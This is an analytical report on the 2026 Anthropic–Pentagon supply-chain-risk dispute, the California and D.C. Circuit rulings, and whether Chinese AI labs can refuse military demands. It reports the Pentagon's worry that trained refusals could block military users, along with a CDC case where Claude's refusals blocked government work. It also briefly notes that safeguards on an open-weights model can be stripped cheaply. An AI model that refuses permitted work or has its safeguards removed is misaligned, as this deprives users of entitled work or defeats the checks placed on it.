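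On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei in person. By Anthropic's account, which the government didn't dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He said nothing about Claude being insecure. But he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it didn't, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

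### The orders of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Agencies like the Pentagon had six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during the phase-out.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This designation is a formal finding that a supplier's products endanger national security, and it shuts them out of covered government work. Hegseth went much further, saying that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, which on its face included Anthropic's cloud providers. He also said that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to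 six months, even though he was calling it a security risk.

Some agencies acted within hours. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, suspended Claude on its shared AI service. The federal personnel office blocked access, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". The Treasury followed the next week, and the agency that looks after the nuclear stockpile told its teams to pause any work that used Claude. Most of these agencies had no part in the dispute over weapons. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break.

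The legal paperwork came afterwards. Michael finished a four-page memo on the risk on 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Judge Lin dates the instruction to 5 March and the appeals court dates it to 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Either way, the period ended at the start of September.

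### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth had made two designations with similar names under different laws. One used section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, a Pentagon procurement law from 2010. The other used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which the heads of other agencies can also use.

A company can challenge a section 3252 designation in an ordinary federal trial court, but a challenge under FASCSA must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic filed in the D.C. Circuit and in a federal trial court in California on 9 March.

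| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the designation excludes | The supplier's products in Pentagon national security systems | The supplier's products in the agency's information technology, including subcontractors' work for the agency |
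| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Emergency ruling | Injunction for Anthropic, 26 March | Stay denied, 8 April |
| Final ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |

On 26 March Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation. She didn't require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from lawfully moving to another supplier. The government appealed but never asked for an emergency stay of the injunction, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

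The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation, in an order signed by all three judges, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The United States was then at war with Iran, and the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against courts managing how the Pentagon gets AI during a conflict, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts. They agreed to hear the case quickly. The order covered only the period while the case continued, but Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called it "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

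From April, civilian agencies could use Claude again and military contractors could do unrelated business with Anthropic, but the Pentagon's own exclusion of the company stayed in force. The Pentagon reaffirmed it on 3 June. Anthropic responded with a second petition in case the first no longer covered the current decision (Foretek 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*), and the court joined the two.

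### The Pentagon's case

The memo of 2 March contains the Pentagon's whole reasoning at the time of the designation. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought someone had crossed its red lines, and that the Pentagon would be depending on a black box controlled by a hostile company. He argued that the risk had grown during the negotiations, as Anthropic insisted on its restrictions, asked for a say in operations and took the dispute to the press.

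In a later court statement, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. If he described it correctly, this request for a say in operations would be alarming, because any commander would dislike having to phone a supplier during an attack. But the call would have applied only to exceptions, and Anthropic could see allowing exceptions as a concession. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its two limits.

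Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude during a military operation. The executive made the remark to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. The evidence doesn't show whether the concern was about law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Michael identified no attempt to stop the operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

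During the litigation, the government backed away from its claim that Anthropic could interfere in the middle of an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that a model on the Pentagon's systems doesn't change after delivery, and that the company can't view it, alter it or switch it off from outside. The government offered nothing to contradict this. Michael had told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but his second statement, filed a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers were writing that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

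Hegseth's comparison with a Boeing plane therefore fits Claude Gov better than it fits most closed models, because Anthropic was no longer involved once it had delivered the model. That makes it harder to argue that the company could interfere with an operation. It is also a little odd that both sides fought so hard over contractual limits when Anthropic had no way to monitor compliance. Presumably each expected Pentagon staff to obey the contract.

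The Pentagon's remaining argument was that Anthropic might train a future model to reflect its own moral judgments without telling the customer. Nobody can inspect a large model's weights and list everything it will refuse to do. At the July hearing, the government warned that undisclosed guardrails could endanger soldiers and civilians, according to Lawfare. Two of the appeals judges took this concern seriously in May. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Katsas said it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

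This worry is reasonable, but it applies to every lab. The Pentagon runs its own tests on each new Claude model before using it, and decides when to install it. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other opaque model, but said Anthropic differed from other labs because the Pentagon no longer trusted it.

*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends that position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thinks a supplier of something essential to a mission creates real uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. A lab that has publicly refused certain uses is more likely than other labs to train its next model to refuse them. But a company planning secret sabotage probably wouldn't argue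 about its objections for three months and then offer to help install a competitor's product.

### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Judge Lin decided the case on 27 August without a trial, because the two sides agreed on nearly all the facts. She ruled for Anthropic on its two most important constitutional claims and on the section 3252 designation.

Lin started from the statute's purpose when she considered whether Anthropic was a supply-chain risk at all. Congress wrote section 3252 out of concern that foreign agents and other hostile groups might hide malicious code in equipment the Pentagon bought. The law defines the risk as one that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as covering secret attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She reasoned that if stubbornness in a negotiation made a supplier an adversary, the definition would no longer limit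 the secretary at all.

The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth had to determine that no less intrusive measure would work and explain to Congress which alternatives he had considered. He said none would work, but Lin found no sign that anyone had considered an alternative, such as ordinary contract rules. The Pentagon's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

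Lin also thought the security rationale was a pretext. Michael wrote his memo one business day after Hegseth had announced the outcome. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Claude as essential. Michael was still trying to close a deal the day after the designation. In April, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had started using it. Each of these facts could have an innocent explanation, since a government may badly need a product and still distrust its maker. Together they are hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic might sabotage its software.

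The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing people for what they say about public issues. Lin relied heavily on the government's own words. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "Silicon Valley ideology", and Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. Lin also noted that the government had admitted in its filings that the danger of secret tampering would exist whatever the contract said. If so, Anthropic couldn't have removed the danger by accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February, and something other than the terms must have driven the decision.

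The government argued that the Pentagon would have reached the same view if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin didn't believe this, since the company had held the same position in private for months and the talks had stayed cordial. At the hearing she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop a company from criticising the president, and the government's lawyer wouldn't answer yes or no.

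The judge also found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by damaging Anthropic's reputation and barring it from federal work without first giving it a chance to respond. With that chance, Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about access to deployed models in a single letter.

The easiest part of the case was Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. His lawyers conceded that no law authorised it and argued that he couldn't have meant it literally. Lin replied that he had called it effective immediately and had never withdrawn it.

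Lin granted a permanent injunction against the measures and refused to delay it by even a week. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action, or no action at all, against the company.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). In a majority opinion written by Katsas and joined by Rao, the court held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for thinking Claude posed the kind of risk FASCSA covers.

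#### "Manipulate" and motive

The last risk FASCSA lists is that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation so as to disrupt or manipulate its use. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing certain tasks. The majority noted that these restrictions had blocked government users more than once. It added that the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

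The law doesn't mention an adversary, but it is still unclear whether "manipulate" requires a bad motive. The words listed with it, "sabotage" and "maliciously", suggest hostility, and courts often read a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific ones before it. But "manipulate" on its own can simply mean to control or adjust something, which any lab does when it trains a model to refuse requests. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives the secretary power over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive".

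Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling. He thinks the legislative history points to different threats. The government's best reply is that Congress had section 3252 as a model and chose broader language in 2018. That choice is good evidence for reading "any person" broadly, but weaker evidence that Congress meant to cover a supplier that openly discloses its limits, because Congress kept the words about sabotage and malice.

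The majority also relied on incidents that Judge Lin had found trivial. One of the blocked government users was probably the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose trouble with Claude in 2025 came up in both cases. Judge Lin wrote in her order that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic promptly worked with it on a fix. The majority saw the refusals as evidence that Anthropic's training can stop a government user from getting work done, which is true even if everyone acted in good faith.

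#### Notice

FASCSA normally requires an agency to warn a supplier and hear its response before excluding it. The agency may delay these steps if an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, but must then give notice as soon as practicable. The majority held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, then given the company a fair chance to object.

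Anthropic says that Hegseth skipped the warning that Congress required. The Pentagon's willingness to keep using Claude for up to six more months weakens its claim of urgency, though it could answer that replacing a model takes time and that it needed to start at once. In August, the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Pentagon should have heard from Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, before labelling it a Chinese military company. That case involved a different statute, but it gives Anthropic a precedent from the same court.

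#### Free speech

On the free speech claim, the majority agreed with Anthropic that the Constitution protects its advocacy on AI safety and that the exclusion clearly harmed the company, but found that the advocacy hadn't caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), by the law professor Eugene Volokh, reproduces this part of the opinion.

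Katsas relied on the order of events. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon gave it a $200 million agreement anyway. Amodei published his essay on AI weapons in January, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only when the company rejected the contract term. Katsas conceded that Hegseth's post was full of "pungent statements", but thought it was in substance a complaint about the refusal.

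The two courts considered nearly the same timeline. The timeline alone can't show whether the Pentagon designated Anthropic for criticizing it publicly or for refusing the term, because Amodei's statement of 26 February did both. Hegseth's ultimatum two days earlier supports the Pentagon's case, since he had already tied the designation to the term and not to anything Anthropic might say. But Michael wrote in his memo that the company's dealings with the press made it riskier, which supports Anthropic's case.

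Each court may well have been right about the measures it reviewed. Anthropic's refusal of a contract term is a plausible reason for the Pentagon to remove Claude from its own systems. It doesn't explain why the Treasury and the State Department had to stop using Claude, or why a military caterer shouldn't buy a subscription. Those broader measures look like punishment. Judge Lin had them before her, but the D.C. Circuit could review only the FASCSA exclusion.

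#### The dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute didn't authorise the Pentagon's action. She would have ruled for Anthropic on that ground alone, so she didn't address the free speech claim. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says she thought Anthropic met the definition of a supply-chain risk, but this seems to be a mistake, since that view would support the majority's result and contradicts Volokh's account.

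During questioning in May, Henderson said she saw no evidence of "maliciousness" despite Michael's best efforts to show it, and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). This suggests she thinks the statute is about malice, in which case she would naturally find that the Pentagon had no case. She had joined the April order that left the designation in force, but that order mainly weighed the harm each side would suffer in the meantime.

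### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably with all its active judges. It argued that the panel had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that the ruling conflicted with Judge Lin's decision and with earlier decisions of the Supreme Court and the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic also warned that American companies now risked punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

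Former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported Anthropic, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The officials included Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, had already objected to the ruling, complaining in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a supply-chain risk.

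As of 20 November the D.C. Circuit had apparently not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse forecasts that it will, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence, and full-court rehearings are rare, but the split between the two courts and the dissent improve Anthropic's chances. A rehearing wouldn't lift the designation by itself. Anthropic would still have to win it, or persuade the court to suspend the exclusion in the meantime.

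### What the dispute cost Anthropic

By September Anthropic had lost most of its classified work for the Pentagon. The 180-day deadline for removing Claude expired within a week of Judge Lin's ruling, so even an immediate win in Washington would probably have come too late to save much of that business.

It's less clear which contracts formally ended. The Clearinghouse says that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government told Judge Lin during the summer that it had not yet terminated the company's federal contracts. The $200 million agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year over two years. That was less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, which the company said in February was running at about $14 billion a year.

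Anthropic told the courts that it stood to lose far more from other customers. More than a hundred businesses contacted it with worries about the designation. One partner, with a contract worth several million dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. The company estimated that if all the measures took effect, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" in total 2026 revenue.

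Anthropic made these forecasts in a lawsuit where large losses helped its case. The government pointed to news reports from April and June that showed the company's revenue growing, and to the rise in its valuation, but didn't rebut the forecasts with figures of its own. Judge Lin gave this evidence little weight because her injunction had been blocking most of the measures since March.

Anthropic has prospered since. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February, and its November listing raised nearly a third of that amount. The D.C. Circuit had already upheld the exclusion by then, so investors knew about it when they bought the shares.

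None of this shows whether Anthropic could have survived Hegseth's original announcement. The ban on dealing with military contractors lasted 27 days before the injunction, during which large suppliers such as Amazon could reasonably wait for a court to rule. If the ban had stood for a year, Anthropic might have had to find new cloud providers among companies that do no business with the US military, and hardly any of those are large enough.

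The dispute also cost other companies money. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members had lost contracts and had to rebuild products that included Claude, without clear guidance on what the rules required. After that experience, a contractor might hesitate to build products with models from the next lab that argues with the Pentagon, however the courts rule.

### What an American lab can still refuse

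An American lab can decline to sell to the Pentagon, and it can reject an "any lawful use" term. Neither court suggested that refusing a contract is illegal, and the government never claimed it was. A lab can't make the Pentagon keep buying from it, and Anthropic never asked for that.

A lab can also criticise the government while it negotiates. Both courts treated Anthropic's statements about AI safety as protected speech. In practice, this protection depends on proving why officials acted. Hegseth and Trump had posted their anger online, which made their motive relatively easy for Judge Lin to establish. If a more careful administration wrote a memo about operational reliability and left out the press coverage, a court would have much less evidence of retaliation.

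The lab keeps its right to sell to everyone else. After the government's concession in California, a defence secretary would struggle to use these statutes to ban military contractors from unrelated business with a lab. But a FASCSA designation can still stop those contractors from using the lab's model in their Pentagon work. A large contractor may find it simpler to drop the model altogether than to keep it out of some projects, so the lab could lose part of its unrelated business too.

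A lab can't count on keeping its place in the Pentagon's supply chain if it refuses a term the Pentagon calls essential. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Pentagon can treat the refusal, together with restrictions trained into the model, as a national security risk. Every major lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so nearly all of them already have such restrictions. The ruling is probably less dangerous for a lab that stays out of government work from the start, as OpenAI once did with classified systems, because the majority was concerned about continued reliance on a model the Pentagon had already installed.

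If the ruling stands, the Pentagon could respond to the next refusal by using only FASCSA, which is worded more broadly than section 3252 and sends challenges only to the D.C. Circuit. Other agency heads could do the same. A lab that refused quietly would have even less protection than Anthropic had, because without public criticism to point to, it would have no obvious claim that the government was punishing its speech.

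## Can a Chinese lab refuse the state?

No Chinese AI lab appears to have publicly refused a demand from the army, the police or the intelligence services. Some labs may still have avoided military work without publicly refusing it. The Chinese military buys much of its AI by advertising for bids, and a company that doesn't want the work can choose not to bid.

Secrecy would probably hide a more direct refusal too. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law requires companies to help the intelligence agencies and to keep secret what they learn from doing so. Since March 2025, rules have also restricted what anyone in China may publish online about the armed forces. According to *Rules on dissemination of military info unveiled* (Jiang, 2025), ten departments issued them, including the internet regulator and the political department of the Central Military Commission, which commands the military.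 Jamestown Foundation's *Military Content Restrictions Could Indicate Trouble Ahead* suggests that officials were worried about leaks, spoofed official websites and posts that made the military look bad, so they probably didn't have AI labs in mind. But a lab that turned the army down and published its reasons, as Anthropic did in February 2026, might well break the rules.

The lack of known refusals is therefore weak evidence. The public knows about Anthropic's dispute because both sides argued in the press and then in court. The same dispute in China might have left no public trace except an unawarded tender.

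### What the Chinese military buys, and from whom

The best data comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines whether new suppliers were really getting work under military–civil fusion, China's policy of using civilian technology and firms for military development. It draws on 2,857 public notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024.

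They found 1,560 winners and looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts. Of these, 243 (72%) were companies that reported no state ownership, 55 were universities and research institutes, and the rest were state-owned companies. Eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers still came from the old defence industry, which also got bigger contracts. State-owned companies' contracts averaged about $747,000, compared with about $170,000 for companies that reported no state ownership.

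"No reported state ownership" is a looser category than "private", because McFaul and colleagues relied on what companies said about themselves. One of the 243, the drone maker Sichuan Tengden, had large investments from two provincial governments. It sold the military a complete combat drone, something only state-owned companies used to do. The definition of AI is also broad and includes drones, virtual-reality platforms and logistics systems as well as language models.

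The most successful supplier in this group was iFlytek Digital, which won 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in iFlytek Digital in 2021, but iFlytek executives were among the new owners. The other companies that McFaul and colleagues profile mostly make drones, satellite software or combat simulations, and none is a start-up frontier lab like DeepSeek or Moonshot.

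The contracts were probably too small to interest those labs. The 2,090 notices that gave a price total $535.5 million, about 1% of what Alibaba alone plans to spend on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Small companies have more reason to bid, because a first public contract can lead to better-paid work that the military offers by invitation, and registered suppliers get subsidies and a better reputation. At least 3,789 organisations bid for the contracts in the study, so the military has little need to force anyone to do this kind of work.

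*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years. Military units asked for software to support targeting decisions and a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. They also asked for facial and gait recognition, tools to recover deleted data, and software to make deepfakes. Budgets were mostly small and deadlines short, often three to six months, which suggests that many of the projects were experiments. There were no requests for major weapons systems.

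These requests are surprisingly frank. Probasco and colleagues think the military wrote them that way to attract companies outside the defence industry, which wouldn't otherwise know what it needed. A company that bids to build deepfake tools for the military can't later say it didn't know their purpose. Some of the requests are also close to the surveillance work that Anthropic refused, and the military evidently expected commercial companies to want the work.

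Both studies cover only public documents. If the army has asked a frontier lab for something highly sensitive, it probably did so in a classified request or a private meeting.

### Using a lab's model without the lab

The army doesn't need a lab's consent to use a language model whose weights it can download. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes requests that named models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. They published these examples in April 2026, ahead of a fuller CSET study, to argue for tighter American chip controls. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises further examples from a November report by two committees of the US House of Representatives.

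| Date of request | Model named | What the military wanted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | A model for an office network, which users could adapt locally | IANS |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A cyber training system with "intelligent attack" functions | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling | McFaul and Bresnick |
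| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document writing, flight-path analysis and image comparison | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek and Qwen | Servers for a command information system | IANS |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax | Software development and AI agents on a network with no internet access | IANS |

A contractor usually turns the model into a working system. In October 2025, the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported dozens of military procurement documents from the previous six months for tools based on DeepSeek. Private companies had won most of the contracts. One of the biggest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which builds computing systems on Huawei chips and has clearance for classified work.

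Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records the same month and found a dozen tenders that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen. Jamestown had given Reuters its findings early, so the two counts don't independently confirm each other, and Reuters couldn't verify all of Jamestown's tenders. Dozens of documents is also a tiny number for a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Together with the later CSET and congressional work, though, these findings leave little doubt that the army wants the models.

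It is much less certain whether the labs are helping. DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't answer Reuters' questions. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, but the article gives no evidence that the support was willing. The tenders don't show this either, because DeepSeek's licence lets a contractor use its models for almost anything without telling the company. The May 2026 project required the models to run with no outside connection, so the four labs could not have monitored the army's use or cut it off.

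Refusals trained into the model wouldn't stop the army for long either. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. It also says a US standards agency considers the model the most capable open-weights model yet for cyber operations.

A lab's consent does matter if the army wants engineers, custom training or a model that the lab hasn't released. There is little evidence on this. The House committees say that people associated with a military cyber unit visited Zhipu's headquarters in Beijing several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits pointed to a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what anyone discussed. The unit could have downloaded Zhipu's published models without a visit, so presumably it wanted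 something else. Zhipu may have provided it, or may have avoided doing so without openly refusing.

Chinese military researchers have reportedly used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, without the American labs' consent, to help train defence systems (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*).

### The robot maker that promised not to arm its robots

The closest thing to a public refusal comes from Unitree, a Hangzhou maker of cheap four-legged robots. In October 2022 it joined Boston Dynamics and four other robotics firms in pledging not to weaponise their robots or help others to do so (Sun 2026, *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers*). No official is known to have asked Unitree for armed robots first, so this was a general promise rather than an answer to a demand.

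Unitree's robots reached the army despite the promise. In May 2024, Chinese state television showed them in an exercise with Cambodian troops. A military video in April 2025 showed one with a rifle on its back, and that July another appeared with a rocket launcher at a college training exercise. Unitree said in August 2025 that it had always been a civilian company and that third parties had made the modifications. Sun thinks this is basically true. In his account, the party brought the military to Unitree without a direct order, a classified contract or the company's consent.

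Unitree could have done more to keep its promise, though. The company and the other signatories had said they would review customers' intended uses "when possible". Kharon, a sanctions-risk research company, went through procurement records and found at least eight university customers licensed for classified defence work. One had stated in 2022 that its purchase was for "weapon science and technology". But a manufacturer that sells cheap robots to nearly anyone can't fully control how they are used. US Marines, for example, armed a Unitree robot with a rocket launcher in November 2023.

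The pledge doesn't seem to have hurt Unitree. Xi Jinping invited its founder to speak at a meeting of entrepreneurs in February 2025, and state-affiliated funds invested that June. Unitree's later stock market filings don't mention any military ties, according to Kharon. Perhaps officials didn't mind the pledge because it never interfered with what they wanted to do. A Chinese AI lab could probably adopt a policy against military use without being punished, provided it didn't try to enforce it.

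### What defiance has cost

China has punished technology companies severely, but the best-known cases concerned share listings, competition and personal data, not refusals to do military work.

In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, was about to raise more than $34 billion in what would have been the largest share sale in history. Authorities suspended the sale two days before trading was due to start. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan ($2.7 billion).

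Nye and Sun treat the fine as a consequence of Alibaba's push for the Ant listing, but the official reason was that Alibaba had pressed merchants to sell only on its own platform. A competition authority in another country might also have punished that. The timing makes a political motive plausible, but the case against Alibaba had a real basis.

The ride-hailing company Didi went ahead with a New York listing in June 2021, reportedly after Chinese officials had urged it to wait. Within days the internet regulator opened a security review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. It fined the company 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) in July 2022 for breaking data laws. As Nye and Sun note, the regulator accused Didi of "feigning compliance while acting in opposition". By then Didi had left the New York exchange. Its app didn't return to the stores until January 2023, and the eighteen months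 without new downloads may well have hurt the company more than the fine.

A frontier lab has good reason to take these cases seriously, because the internet regulator that took down Didi's app also decides which chatbots may launch. Anthropic lost a government contract, whereas the Chinese state went after Alibaba's and Didi's main businesses, and no court stepped in to limit the damage to either company.

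But Ant and Didi had both gone ahead with something that officials disliked, which is different from declining to do a job. Officials may care much less about a lab that doesn't want an army contract, especially if many other companies do, or they may care more because national defence is at stake. No public case settles this.

### When companies have pushed back

The best example of Chinese technology companies refusing to hand something over comes from consumer lending. In 2018 the central bank backed a new personal credit agency, Baihang, to pool information about borrowers. Affiliates of Alibaba and Tencent were among its shareholders. In September 2019 the Financial Times reported that the two groups were declining to give Baihang their customers' loan data. The data was valuable because it helped them decide whom to lend to, and Baihang would have shared it with their competitors.

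Their refusal held for about two years. In September 2021, with Ant under orders to restructure, its consumer credit service Huabei said it would share data with the central bank's own credit database. The companies could resist a state-backed agency while their relationship with regulators was fairly relaxed, but Ant, at least, gave way when that changed. Baihang was also in a weak position, because it was a company asking its own shareholders for data and had none of the powers of the police or the intelligence services.

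This dispute was about money, as were the chip purchases and the Manus sale that Beijing had to block. Companies presumably fight harder over money than over the ethics of a targeting system.

Companies also bargain over rules before they take effect. The first draft of China's generative AI measures, in April 2023, would have required generated content to be true and accurate, and would have made providers guarantee the accuracy of their training data. No lab could have met those requirements. The final version, in July, instead required "effective measures" to improve quality and exempted research and internal company use. Academics and lawyers had also objected to the draft, so the changes weren't due to the labs alone.

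Investors can have the same effect without lobbying. In December 2023 a draft limit on spending in online games cut the market value of Tencent and its rival NetEase by tens of billions of dollars, and the regulator removed the draft from its website the next month. Officials do back down when a policy threatens growth, which may help a lab fighting a costly safety rule. It wouldn't help much against a secret request from an intelligence agency, because investors wouldn't know about it.

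The Private Economy Promotion Law, in force since May 2025, was meant to reassure companies after the crackdown. It forbids fines and levies that have no basis in law, and allows the state to requisition property only within its legal powers and with fair compensation. This could help a company whose local government tries to raise money through fines. But the law gives nobody a right to refuse a lawful order, and it says private business owners should support the party's leadership. Nye and Sun call it a political statement of intent. Two months before it passed, Xi had told leading entrepreneurs that the private sector "must unify thinking and action" with the party.

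### Could a lab sue?

Under the Administrative Litigation Law, a Chinese company can sue a government agency over a fine, a refused licence, a seizure of property or an unlawful demand that it perform some duty. If a city's police with no legal basis ordered a lab to build them a surveillance model, the lab could in theory ask a court to cancel the order.

The exceptions cover most of the cases that matter here. The law bars suits over acts of state. It also allows suits only against administrative agencies, and the army isn't one, so a lab generally couldn't sue a military unit. The Supreme People's Court has excluded actions that the police and state security agencies take under their criminal investigation powers. Under the Data Security Law, the result of a national security review of a company's data handling is final.

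Even when a court can hear the case, the local party organisation influences judges' careers, and a judge would need a lot of courage to rule against a security agency. Private plaintiffs sometimes win against local governments over land or fines. Alibaba and Didi, which could afford any lawyer in China, both said publicly that they accepted their penalties.

Chinese companies are willing to sue a defence ministry when they expect a fair hearing. The phone maker Xiaomi sued the Pentagon in Washington in 2021 for listing it as a Chinese military company, won an injunction and was removed from the list. Large companies almost never bring such cases at home, presumably because they think that they would lose or that winning would make things worse.

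A lab that disliked a request would probably do better to avoid arguing about it. It could say that it was short of chips or engineers, or point the army to its published weights and suggest a contractor. If the request came from a city or a single military unit, the lab might find a more senior official to take its side. This is a guess, because public records wouldn't show these tactics. Didi's experience suggests that they could also backfire, because the regulator treated pretending to comply as an aggravating factor.

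### How Chinese commentators saw the Anthropic dispute

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon drew a lot of attention in China but little sympathy for Anthropic. The company had barred Chinese-controlled firms from its services and lobbied for chip controls. The week of the Pentagon's ultimatum, it also accused three Chinese labs of copying its models' abilities on an industrial scale. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* recounts that many Chinese readers enjoyed seeing Anthropic get a label they associated with Huawei.

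ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, says many Chinese observers think China settled the question years ago, because nobody there ever pretended an AI company could set its own limits on military use. This is partly ChinaTalk's own summary. The supporting article it quotes, from the business site TMTPost, says idealists who try to balance commerce and ethics will end up "under the wheels of power", which is as much a prediction about the United States as a description of China. Someone on a Taiwanese internet forum put it more bluntly, asking whether DeepSeek's founder would dare to tell the Chinese army what it could and couldn't use his model for.

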